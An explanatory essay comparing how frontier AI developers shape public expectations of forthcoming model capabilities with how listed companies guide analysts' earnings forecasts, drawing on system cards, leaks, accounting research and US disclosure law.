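# How AI developers shape expectations of upcoming capabilities, and what this does to public foresight

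## How the capabilities of a coming AI model become known

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, and their staff see what the next system can do before anyone else. Investors, customers, governments and forecasters have to guess, based partly on what those companies choose to tell them. Listed firms in other industries use a similar advantage to steer stock analysts through earnings guidance, which is a company's public forecast of its profits. The question is whether AI developers do the same with low forecasts, selective demonstrations and careful timing, and how this affects public foresight. Public foresight is the ability of people outside the developers to anticipate advances early enough to act on them.

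A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A capability expectation is what an outsider believes a future model will be able to do, and by when. People act on these expectations before the model exists. For example, a bank decides whether to replace old software this year, and a legislature decides whether a bill can wait.

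### From training to release

Developers learn what a large model can do gradually, as they build and test it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the usual process. Staff first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, then test it and train it further until they are satisfied with the results.

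During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic's documents use the word "snapshot"). Staff can test a checkpoint while training continues, so they can form a fair idea of the model's capabilities before it is finished. At this stage, only the training team and whoever it reports to know the results.

The public record of what happens next is unusually good for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely. Internal deployment began on February 24. The term means a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. Such use spreads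 knowledge of the model's capabilities from one team to much of the company. By then, the private lead, the time between a developer learning of a capability and the public learning of it, has already begun.

Developers also learn things from internal use that their tests missed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of such use, says that companies may discover what a system can do, for good or ill, only by working with it, since nobody outside knows whether internal systems get the same assessment as released ones. Some of that has since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted use before staff could use Astra more broadly as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the same launch mentions an alignment evaluation, a check for unintended behaviour, that could block internal use.

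Selected outsiders get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external testers, including government organisations, and to a limited set of partners that maintain important software. The partners could use it only for cybersecurity. Developers then release most models to the public, sometimes in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations in early September 2026 and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Even after general release, some of a model's capabilities can remain out of public view. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same network with the same weights, but the public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted users.

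Developers do not release every model to the public. Nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and conceded that it trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The best model the public could use was therefore not the best that existed. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on what companies will do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the participants are close to the work.

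### Benchmarks and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare different models on one scale. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified contains programming problems. Forecasters like benchmarks because anyone can check a predicted score against the published one.

Test scores are still only a rough guide. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real work. Many benchmarks cover a narrow set of tasks, and the training data for some models included the questions. So even a developer with a full set of scores does not know exactly what customers will be able to do with the model, which matters when judging later how much the developer could have told them.

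Developers also change which benchmarks they report. The capabilities chapter of the April card for Mythos Preview has sections on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench. Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on GPQA Diamond or SWE-bench Verified, though it keeps sections on other SWE-bench variants, and it uses version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench. A developer has good reason to drop a test on which every recent model does well, but these changes make it harder for outsiders to compare the April and September results.

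Both of those documents are system cards, in which developers describe a model, the tests they ran and the risks they found. Developers usually publish them on the day of release. The cards are long (the September one runs past 200 pages) and cover far more than capability. Anthropic's includes misuse, cybersecurity, the model's honesty and its possible welfare. The card is the fullest account most outsiders will get, and it arrives near the end of the process. It mostly describes the finished model, so readers learn little about which checkpoint first showed a given ability, or when.

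The developer also writes the model card. Anthropic ran most of the September tests in-house, and its outside testers worked on varying versions of the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted the limits of this arrangement in September 2026, writing of model cards and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) comments on this passage. Cards can also be wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

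### Channels to the outside

Before a developer publishes a coming model's card, outsiders infer the model's capabilities from other sources, only some of which the developer controls.

Executives forecast capabilities and also describe current progress. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic published a statement that predicted a very advanced level of AI "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. It described this level by analogy and set no test score, so readers would have trouble judging later whether the forecast had come true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. This claim supported his argument for slowing down, but it also informed readers about the pace of work inside the companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles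 for AI legislation and also reported voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them.

Developers also give selective previews, showing chosen results from a model that outsiders cannot yet freely test. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Some previews reach very few people. Anthropic, for example, planned a two-day retreat in the English countryside where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

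Research papers are a slower route. They can reveal a method that later models will use, and some developers explain in detail how they build their systems. But Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most of the advanced models, and least about models in internal use.

The plans for that retreat became public through a leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft announcement that called Mythos the most powerful model the company had ever developed. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing such a model with early customers. Other leaks come from people, as in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too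 unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources to describe models that neither company had released. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* expected insiders to keep leaking milestones, and said that a culture of boasting about capabilities also helps make news public.

Governments learn about some capabilities by testing models. CAISI, a US government centre, has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for national security risks before release, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a further voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.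 The order provides for nondisclosure terms and a classified benchmarking process, so most of what officials learn this way will not become public.

Regulators depend on developers to give them access to models. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or what they can do, and "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, partly in public system cards and partly in the private reports that newer laws in California, New York and the European Union call for.

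Finally, forecasters can plot the results of earlier models and extend the line, which requires nothing from the developer beyond its past releases. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At the time of their report, agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer half an hour. If difficulty means the time a programmer needs, the trend gives 30 × 2^(12/7), or about 98 minutes, a year later. This method misses a sudden jump inside a company until the company publishes, because the line is based only on public models. Anthropic judged the gains of Mythos Preview to be above the trend it had observed before, so a forecaster who extended the public line in March 2026 would probably have underestimated the model.

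### Who is listening

News of a coming AI model reaches a more varied audience than a listed company's profit forecast, which goes mainly to analysts and investors. News that helps the developer with one group may hurt it with another.

Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to define the market for business AI and to persuade investors that they deserve enormous valuations when they sell shares to the public. High expectations help persuade investors, but they can help or hurt sales, because a firm that hears about a much better model may sign a contract sooner or put off buying the current one. Rivals take the same news as a reason to hurry. Once they have access to a model, they can copy some of its ability by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

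If governments expect a dangerous model, they may tighten rules or prepare their own networks for it. Forecasters turn whatever they hear into probabilities, which officials and journalists pass on. The public mostly gets the news late and secondhand, though people also make long-term decisions that depend on it, such as what to study.

One can construct a motive for almost anything a developer says, or doesn't say, about a coming model. A bold forecast might be aimed at investors, a modest one at regulators, and silence at rivals. This is a reason to be careful with arguments from motive alone.

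### Management, error, secrecy and hype

Expectations management means choosing what to say, show or withhold to move others' forecasts in a direction that serves the speaker. Three other things can look similar to outsiders. A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. The best public score on a coding benchmark is 60 out of 100, and outsiders expect the next model from a company called Tarn to score 65.

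- **Expectations management.** A checkpoint at Tarn already scores 80. The chief executive tells reporters to expect "about 65", so that the launch will look like a triumph. This is a lowball forecast, one set below what the speaker privately expects.
- **Honest error.** Tarn's researchers predict 65 in public and believe it. Post-training goes better than they had hoped, and the finished model scores 80.
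- **Plain secrecy.** The checkpoint scores 80, and Tarn keeps quiet because the model is good at breaking into computers and software makers need time to repair their products. Tarn would keep just as quiet if outsiders expected 95.
- **Hype.** The checkpoint scores 62 and nothing in the training results promises much more. Tarn announces that the model will reach 80, and it comes out at 62.

Forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive number means the model did better than forecast. For anyone who believed Tarn's hype, the error is 62 − 80 = −18. In each of the other three cases, it is 80 − 65 = +15. A run of positive errors therefore cannot show by itself that a developer has been managing expectations. Showing that also requires knowing what the company privately expected when it spoke, and why it spoke or kept silent, and outsiders rarely know either.

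Real cases are less clear-cut than Tarn's. Hype can be expectations management, if the speaker inflates a claim to impress investors, or it can come from unplanned enthusiasm. A company can hold a model back for safety and also enjoy the surprise when the model appears. It can also stay silent for the ordinary reason of protecting trade secrets.

The Mythos leak can be read as an accident or as deliberate publicity. Anthropic blamed "human error" in the system it uses to publish its blog, and security professionals told Fortune that this system makes uploaded files public by default. The newsletter The Rundown AI was suspicious and compared the episode to earlier OpenAI leaks in which "conveniently timed rumors doubled as free hype". The files Nolan described included old banners and logos and an item about an employee's parental leave, which would be odd things to plant. That makes an accident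 more likely, though the company could benefit from the publicity either way.

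## How listed companies guide earnings expectations

Outsiders rarely know what an AI developer privately expected when it made a public statement. Accounting researchers have the same problem with listed companies, but they have a far longer record to study. Thousands of US firms report profits every quarter, and commercial databases keep the forecasts that analysts and managers made beforehand. Researchers can therefore compare tens of thousands of forecasts with outcomes and look for patterns that honest error would be unlikely to produce.

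Most of the analysts work for brokerage firms. They forecast each company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares. The average or median of their forecasts is called the consensus, and a company that reports at least that much has "met or beaten" expectations.

A walk-down is the lowering of analysts' forecasts until a firm can meet or beat them. Suppose analysts begin a quarter expecting a firm to earn $1.00 a share, while its managers privately expect about 92 cents. The managers announce that earnings will be between 88 and 92 cents. Analysts cut their forecasts to 90 cents, and the firm reports 92. Journalists write that the firm beat expectations by 2 cents, even though it earned 8 cents less than analysts first forecast.

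Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, set out the conditions under which managers can bring analysts' forecasts down to a level the firm can beat. Analysts must start too high, as earlier studies had found they usually do. Managers must be able to move the forecasts, which they can do by choosing what to disclose and when. Analysts must go along with this, and they have reason to, because a manager who dislikes a forecast can stop returning the analyst's calls. Investors must also reward the firm for beating the forecast without caring much how it did so. Earlier research had found that missing the forecast lowers the share price more than beating it by the same amount raises it, so a cent or two around the consensus can matter a lot.

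Managers also care about the share price just after results come out, usually because that is when they sell shares. By 1997, 80% of firms barred insiders from trading for a period before results, which pushed insiders' sales into the weeks afterwards. Firms also tend to issue new shares in those weeks. Stock options became a much larger part of executive pay during the 1990s, and a 1991 rule change let many executives sell shares as soon as they exercised an option. Before then, they had to wait six months or give up the profit.

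### Evidence from share sales

Richardson and colleagues tested this account on 53,653 firm-quarters (one firm in one quarter) from 1984 to 2001. In every part of that period, analysts' forecasts started too high and came down as the results approached. In the 1980s, the final forecasts were typically still slightly too high. From 1992 onwards, the median final forecast was about one cent a share below the result.

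In the same study, firms whose directors and officers were net sellers of company shares in the 20 trading days after an earnings announcement had met or beaten the final forecast 66% of the time, compared with 54% where these insiders were net buyers. The pattern for new share issues was similar but smaller. After adjusting for size, growth and profitability, a firm that issued shares worth 10% of its market value in the following quarter was about 3% more likely to have met or beaten the forecast than one that issued none.

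A firm can beat forecasts before its managers sell shares without having guided analysts down. It may have a good quarter that nobody foresaw, and the managers may sell because the price has gone up. To test this explanation, the study looked only at quarters in which the first forecast was too high, and measured how often the last forecast was low enough for the firm to meet or beat. This happened in 27% of these quarters when insiders went on to sell and 21% when they bought. Good luck would more often leave the first forecast too low as well, so the result fits guidance better than luck. But the gap is only six percentage points, and the study inferred guidance from the forecasts and trades because it could not observe any directly.

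### The price of a public warning

If managers talk forecasts down to support the share price, the price should rise more when the company beats the lowered forecast than it fell on the warning. *The stock price effects from downward earnings guidance versus beating analysts' forecasts* (Rees and Twedt, 2010) tests this using 8,635 pieces of quarterly guidance that 2,751 firms issued between 1993 and 2006. It pairs each firm that gave guidance with one of similar size in the same industry that gave none that quarter. Both firms' results also had to differ from the first consensus forecast in the same direction, by amounts within five cents of each other. The paired firms therefore had about equally good or bad news, and the main difference was that only one had given guidance before reporting.

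Some 63% of the guidance was negative, meaning below the consensus at the time. Guiding firms went on to meet or beat their own guidance 79% of the time, while silent firms met or beat the analysts' consensus 55% of the time. Because Rees and Twedt used a different benchmark for each group, the gap is not strong evidence that guidance produces beatable forecasts. Kim and Park (2011), in *Are all management earnings forecasts created equal?*, cite a count by the data company Thomson Financial that used analysts' expectations for both groups. Among large US firms from 2001 to 2006, those that gave guidance beat expectations 65% of the time, compared with 63% for those that gave none.

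After adjusting for the size of the earnings news, Rees and Twedt found that downward guidance lowered a firm's share price by about 9.3% over the quarter. Beating the forecast later raised the price by significantly less. Even when the quarter's total shortfall was only one to five cents a share, the median return was 4.1 percentage points lower for firms that had issued guidance than for firms that had not.

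Firms that warn may tend to have other bad news on the way, in which case investors are right to mark them down. Rees and Twedt still found the penalty when they added the following three quarters' earnings to their comparison, and when they separately applied a standard correction for the fact that firms choose whether to guide. These checks weaken that explanation, though they can't rule out bad news that took longer than a year to show up in profits.

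If this is right, a manager with bad news who cares only about the share price should say nothing. Some companies may have reached the same conclusion. In surveys by the National Investor Relations Institute, a professional body, the share of members who gave earnings guidance fell from 77% in 2003 to 51% in 2007. Managers have other reasons to warn investors, such as reducing the risk of a lawsuit. The study also covers only public numerical guidance. A finance chief who telephoned analysts and talked their forecasts down a cent or two at a time might have beaten those forecasts without the sudden fall in share price.

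### Why private and public guidance can point in opposite directions

In *Expectations Management* (2013), Versano and Trueman built a mathematical model of a manager who can give earnings guidance to the public and, privately, to an analyst. The manager in their model biases the private guidance down and the public guidance up, although one would expect a downward bias in both.

The model starts from what investors learn when a firm beats a forecast. A firm's earnings, *e*, are the sum of two parts: *m*, which reflects the quality of the firm and partly carries over into the next period, and *i*, which reflects market conditions and does not. All of these are measured as departures from what investors expected at the outset. The analyst studies market conditions and learns *i*. In the simplest version, with accurate accounts and no guidance, the analyst's forecast *F* is equal to *i*. Investors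 can then work out the firm's quality by subtraction, as *e* − *F*, and the share price after the results is

*P* = *e* + *p*(*e* − *F*),

where *p*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the quality component carries over. Take earnings of 10 and a *p* of 0.5. If the analyst forecast 8, the price is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. If the analyst forecast 6, it is 12. The same profit is worth more after a lower forecast, because earning 10 in a bad market suggests a better firm. So a reward for beating forecasts can exist even when investors are fully rational.

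The model also includes a manager, who has an imperfect early estimate of earnings. The manager gives one forecast to the public and another to the analyst, and can bias either one but incurs a penalty for doing so. Outsiders don't know exactly how large the penalty is for this manager, so they can't simply subtract the bias.

When a firm privately gives an analyst a lower forecast than it believes, the analyst publishes a lower forecast too. Investors cannot see the private conversation, so they attribute some of the drop to poor market conditions and credit the firm for doing well despite them.

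Investors can see the public forecast, so they can allow for its direct effect on the analyst. But they can also use it to infer what the manager forecast privately, since both forecasts come from the same early estimate. A high public forecast suggests that the manager told the analyst something encouraging. If the analyst's own forecast is still modest, investors conclude that the analyst must have seen a poor market, and again they credit the firm. The manager therefore has a reason to shade the public forecast up. This upward bias is smaller than the bias in the private guidance when the manager faces the same penalty for each kind of shading, and it disappears if there is no private guidance.

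These directions depend on the quality of the accounts. When reported earnings contain enough random noise, investors rely on the analyst to learn what the firm really earned, so a higher forecast becomes good news. In the model, this happens when the variance of the noise exceeds *p* times the variance of *m*. The manager then guides the analyst up in private and the public down, and beating the forecast lowers the price.

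On average, the manager gains nothing from this bias, because investors know the incentives and price the shares correctly overall, yet the manager still bears its consequences. A manager who could commit to avoiding the bias would do so, and in the model a policy of never issuing public forecasts is one such commitment. Without a commitment, investors assume the bias is there, so a manager who left it out would appear to run a worse firm.

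Versano and Trueman did not test the model on data, and it leaves out most of the reasons real firms give guidance. But it shows that a single motive can produce optimism for one audience and pessimism for another, which may matter for AI developers too.

### The US rules on guidance

Until 2000, managers in the United States could legally give their view of coming results to a few chosen analysts. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted that year, ended most of this. When a listed company tells market professionals, or shareholders likely to trade on the news, something a reasonable investor would consider important, it must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must tell the public promptly. The rule doesn't require companies to forecast anything, and it exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information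 confidential.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that protects companies in private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including earnings forecasts, that turn out wrong. Investors who sue over such a statement generally lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. The safe harbour does not bind the SEC. It covers companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public.

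The safe harbour is meant to let companies share what they expect without being sued for honest mistakes. It probably also protects forecasts that are deliberately set slightly low. A manager who expects 92 cents and forecasts 90, with the usual warnings attached, looks prudent, and a court would struggle to establish what the manager believed. Kim and Park mention an earlier study of guidance that called for revising the law.

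Versano and Trueman's model suggests that closing the private channel should have reduced the bias in public guidance as well. But public guidance became more pessimistic after 2000.

### Why the top of the range matters

Managers usually give a range instead of a single number. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers’ expectations?*, found that ranges made up 38% of quarterly guidance in 1996 and 87.5% in 2010. Researchers and journalists had generally taken the middle of the range as the manager's real forecast. The authors checked this against 30,106 ranges by measuring where actual earnings fell:

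position = (actual earnings − midpoint) ÷ half the width of the range.

A result at the bottom of the range scores −1, one at the midpoint scores 0 and one at the top scores 1. In the example at the start of this section, the firm forecast 88 to 92 cents and earned 92, so its score is (92 − 90) ÷ 2 = 1.

From 1996 to 2001 the median score was 0, so the midpoint of the range was a fair guide to earnings. From 2002 to 2010 the median was 1, which means earnings at the top of the range. Earnings exceeded the top 46% of the time and matched it exactly another 16%. If managers' private expectations were right on average, they expected earnings near the top of the range they gave.

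High scores could reflect honest error. In 2009 and 2010 the median score rose to about 2, and the authors suggest that managers may have expected the economy to do worse after the financial crisis than it did. A steady habit of caution could also explain high scores. The best evidence against both explanations comes from 4,093 firm-quarters in which managers issued more than one range. In the later period, the average score was 0.06 for the first range and 1.30 for the last. Managers should know more as the quarter goes on, yet their ranges became more pessimistic relative to the result. Accounting tricks can't explain the difference, because both ranges are compared with the same reported number.

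Analysts barely corrected for this. In the 30 days after guidance in 2002–2010, their consensus scored an average of 0.11, while earnings averaged 1.20, so they had corrected about 9% of the bias. Investors were harder to mislead. When the old consensus lay between the midpoint and the top of a new range, the midpoint implied bad news, but the average share price change was not statistically significant. Price movements were most consistent with investors treating the top of the range as the real forecast.

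Professional analysts see many of these ranges, so it is hard to believe that they failed to notice. Ciconte and colleagues think the analysts were helping managers, on whom they depend for information. They point to "whisper" forecasts, in which an analyst publishes one number and tells clients a higher one. If so, the published consensus was a poor record of what well-informed people expected.

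### How common is the walk-down?

Most studies of the walk-down use the consensus forecast, which can hide what individual analysts do. *Understanding Analyst Behavior* (Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn, 2022) instead compares each analyst's first and last forecast of a firm's annual earnings. It covers 182,712 combinations of analyst, firm and year between 2002 and 2017, and sorts each into one of four groups.

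| First forecast | Last forecast | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above actual earnings | Below (a walk-down) | 23.6% |
| Above | Above | 24.5% |
| Below | Below | 39.6% |
| Below | Above | 12.3% |

Fewer than a quarter of the cases were walk-downs. The average forecast still fell over the year as forecasts moved closer to the result, because those that started too high missed by more than twice as much as those that started too low. Many of the high forecasts never dropped below the result. If analysts were aiming for a number the company could beat, their forecasts should have finished just below the result, but those that started high were about as likely to finish just above it, except among those that had been nearly right to begin with.

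Walk-downs also showed no link with guidance. They made up 22.9% of cases in years when managers gave guidance and 24.1% in years when they did not, which counts against the view that managers cause them.

These findings don't directly overturn the earlier ones. Richardson and colleagues studied quarterly earnings up to 2001, mostly before Regulation Fair Disclosure, and Jensen and colleagues studied annual earnings after it. Firms may also manage expectations by keeping low forecasts low. In the newer data, the two groups of forecasts that ended below the result together made up 63% of the total, and most of those had been low from the start. Forecasts were more likely to start low in years with guidance, and those that started low tended to finish just under the result. Keeping a low forecast low lets a firm beat it, as bringing down a high one does, and may be easier.

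A lot of guidance seems meant simply to inform. Kim and Park sorted 22,785 quarterly forecasts that managers issued between 1995 and 2005. They classed 48% as expectations management, meaning the forecast was at or below both the consensus and the eventual result (excluding cases where all three were equal). They classed another 45% as communication, meaning the forecast fell outside the first group but was closer to the result than the consensus had been. Most of the remaining 7% pushed expectations too high. The expectations-management share rose slightly after Regulation Fair Disclosure, from 46% to 49%.

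The 48% probably overstates deliberate steering, because the test also counts managers who gave an honest warning and then had a better month than expected. Kim and Park report that firms in this group met or beat the final consensus 95% of the time, but a high rate was likely because the test selected only firms whose results matched or exceeded their own guidance. Insider selling after the results was also more common in this group, which is stronger evidence of steering and fits Richardson and colleagues' account.

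Guidance can serve the firm and still leave outsiders better informed. Kim and Park found that analysts' errors shrank on average after all three kinds of guidance. In Ciconte and colleagues' figures for 2002–2010, forecasts improved when the old consensus was above the whole of the new range. The consensus went from 8.9 cents too high on average to 0.7 cents too low, and 72% of these firms met or beat it, compared with 19% if analysts had not revised their forecasts. But forecasts got worse when the old consensus was already in the upper half of the range. Guidance moved it from 0.4 cents too low on average to 1.4 cents too low, and raised the firms' chances of beating it from 64% to 76%.

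## What would show that AI developers do the same

Accounting researchers still disagree about how often managers steer analysts' expectations, even with tens of thousands of quarters of company data to study. Nobody has comparable records for AI models, so the case that AI developers steer expectations rests mostly on an analogy with listed firms. The case has four premises: developers know more than outsiders about what their upcoming models can do, they gain when outsiders' expectations move in a certain direction, they can move those expectations, and they do so deliberately, for that gain.

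The conclusion requires all four conditions, but most of the dispute is about purpose. Almost any company with an unreleased product has private knowledge, something to gain and some influence over what people expect, even if it would never slant a forecast.

Researchers can test the argument for listed firms because earnings are a single number, which auditors check and firms publish on a roughly fixed date. Databases hold the consensus forecast from beforehand, and the same people repeat the exercise every quarter. AI capabilities mostly lack these features, so each premise is harder to test.

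### How capabilities differ from earnings

Developers presumably know more than outsiders, but less exactly than a finance chief knows earnings. Accounting rules define earnings per share, and late in a quarter the finance chief can come close to the final figure. A developer has many test results, mostly from its own staff, and no rule for combining them. Suppose outsiders expect the next model from Tarn, the hypothetical company introduced earlier, to score 65 on a coding test and 50 on a medical one, and it scores 80 and 42. Tarn will probably lead its announcement with the coding score, and a critic will point to the medical one. To calculate a forecast error, people have to agree on the measure, preferably before the results are known.

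Timing causes a different problem, because a developer can usually wait for a better result, while a listed company has to report on schedule even after a bad quarter. Suppose outsiders expect 65, the latest checkpoint scores 62, and each further month of training adds three points. If Tarn waits two months, it launches at 68 and beats expectations, even though nobody at the company has made a forecast. Developers that wait until a model is impressive before releasing it will therefore tend to beat expectations. Manufacturers of all kinds hold back products that aren't ready, so the waiting need not be a form of steering. Forecasts with a deadline largely avoid the problem, because a delay then counts as a miss.

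Developers can probably move expectations, since outsiders have few other sources on unreleased models, but the effect is hard to measure. When a listed firm issues guidance, researchers can compare the consensus forecast before and after. Expectations about AI are scattered across forecasting sites, surveys, trend lines and social media. Most upcoming models have no agreed forecast, so people can disagree afterwards about what was expected.

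Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 led to a disagreement of this kind, though about the company's value and not its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported a range of $70 to $78 a share, which put the valuation well below the $2 trillion that some people had floated weeks before. The shares sold at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, took this as a sign of strong demand. Two weeks later, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relayed a Financial Times report that treated the same $1.5 trillion as a shortfall. Both descriptions are accurate, but they compare the valuation with different expectations. AI shares had been falling when Anthropic set the range, and banks often start share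 sales with a cautious range and raise the price if orders are strong, so the sequence may not be a walk-down, though it looks like one.

How often a company reports affects how much it can gain by setting low expectations. Analysts and investors see a listed company's results every three months, so they can learn its managers' habits and allow for them. A frontier developer launches a few major models a year, and the benchmarks change in between, so outsiders are less likely to notice if it habitually understates what is coming. But quarterly reporting also creates much of the reward for listed companies, whose share prices can react immediately when they beat a forecast by a cent. A developer without listed shares doesn't get that reward when it launches a model.

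### What each audience's belief is worth

The table lists predictions about the incentives each audience creates. It does not show how developers have behaved.

| Audience | What its belief is worth to the developer | Main push on the message | Possible push the other way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | A higher price for each share sold | Up | Down, if the company must soon report results that investors will compare with its promises |
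| Regulators | Lighter rules, or rules and contracts that suit the developer | Down to avoid restrictions, or up to win support for a law or government business | Depends on the rule under discussion |
| Rivals | Time before they respond | Down | Up, to discourage a weaker rival from competing |
| Customers before a launch | Continued sales of the current model, and a launch that impresses | Down | Up, if a customer is about to sign with a competitor |

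The value of investors' belief is the easiest to quantify. Anthropic (2026) reported that it sold about 1.1 billion shares in the public offering and another 313 million privately at the same price, so each extra dollar on the share price raised about $1.4 billion. Selling at $83 instead of $78, the top of the price range, raised about $7 billion more. Only part of that amount depends on what investors think future models will do. Krudy quotes Will Hobbs, an investment chief who thought the shares were too expensive and mentioned doubts about the size of the market and how well the company could compete.

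The audiences also overlap. Google competes with Anthropic and was one of the seven companies that bought shares privately. A public statement reaches investors, rivals and regulators at once, so a developer that wanted to raise one group's expectations and lower another's would have to do some of it in private. This is another reason public statements are incomplete evidence.

A developer can also present capability and danger differently. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed to sell shares, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". High capability with modest danger is most likely to appeal to investors. A developer might present the same capability to a regulator mainly as a reason for new rules. Mowshowitz also describes such filings as mostly boilerplate,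 so convention may explain some of the mild tone.

### What US disclosure law covers

The rules on earnings guidance apply mainly to AI developers with listed shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for years. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had publicly filed to sell shares. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after a sale that CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) described as the largest initial public offering ever.

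OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. It had confidentially submitted a draft filing by June and announced this because it expected a leak, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive, ruled out a 2026 listing in September and gave work on safety and alignment as a reason. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) attributed that expectation to a November statement by the company's president, Greg Brockman. The report that Faisal relayed put the planned date in the first half of 2027. It also said that OpenAI had cut its target for a private funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because demand fell short. Weak demand would be another good reason to delay a listing, but the report doesn't establish that it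 was Altman's reason in September.

Regulation Fair Disclosure therefore now covers Anthropic and Alphabet, but not OpenAI. OpenAI has told investors that it expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, according to Faisal. A listed company that gave such a forecast to a few shareholders without a confidentiality agreement would generally have to publish it too.

The same rule would probably apply if Anthropic told a stock analyst that its next model was far better than expected. But Anthropic can still show a model to customers, outside testers or officials without telling everyone else.

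Private companies do come under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying or selling securities. *Walk Ups versus Walk Downs* (Cohen, Marcus and colleagues, 2013) quotes an earlier researcher's view that anything a company discloses must, under this rule, be "complete and accurate". But the rule does not require companies to disclose everything they know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Tarn would probably not breach the rule by saying nothing about a checkpoint that scores 80, but it might if it told people buying its shares to expect 65.

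Listing also changes a developer's legal protection for forecasts. The 1995 safe harbour can now protect Anthropic's new forecasts, but not OpenAI's. Securities law restricts how a company may promote itself to investors before and during its first public share sale. A company in this "quiet period" may say less about its future products simply because its lawyers advised it to.

### Four tests

So the law gives outsiders little help in finding out what a developer privately expected. They have to judge from the record, and four tests can help to separate steering from the alternatives:

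1. The speaker held contrary private information when speaking.
2. Across a full set of forecasts, the errors lean one way.
3. The lean follows the audience or the incentive.
4. Innocent explanations fit the facts worse.

The test of private information requires dated evidence, such as internal scores, messages, sworn testimony or a system card that records when a checkpoint first showed an ability. The evidence must also show what the speaker knew, because a chief executive may repeat last month's estimate without knowing that a research team got a much better result yesterday. For a selective preview, the equivalent evidence would show that the company had seen poor results and left them out.

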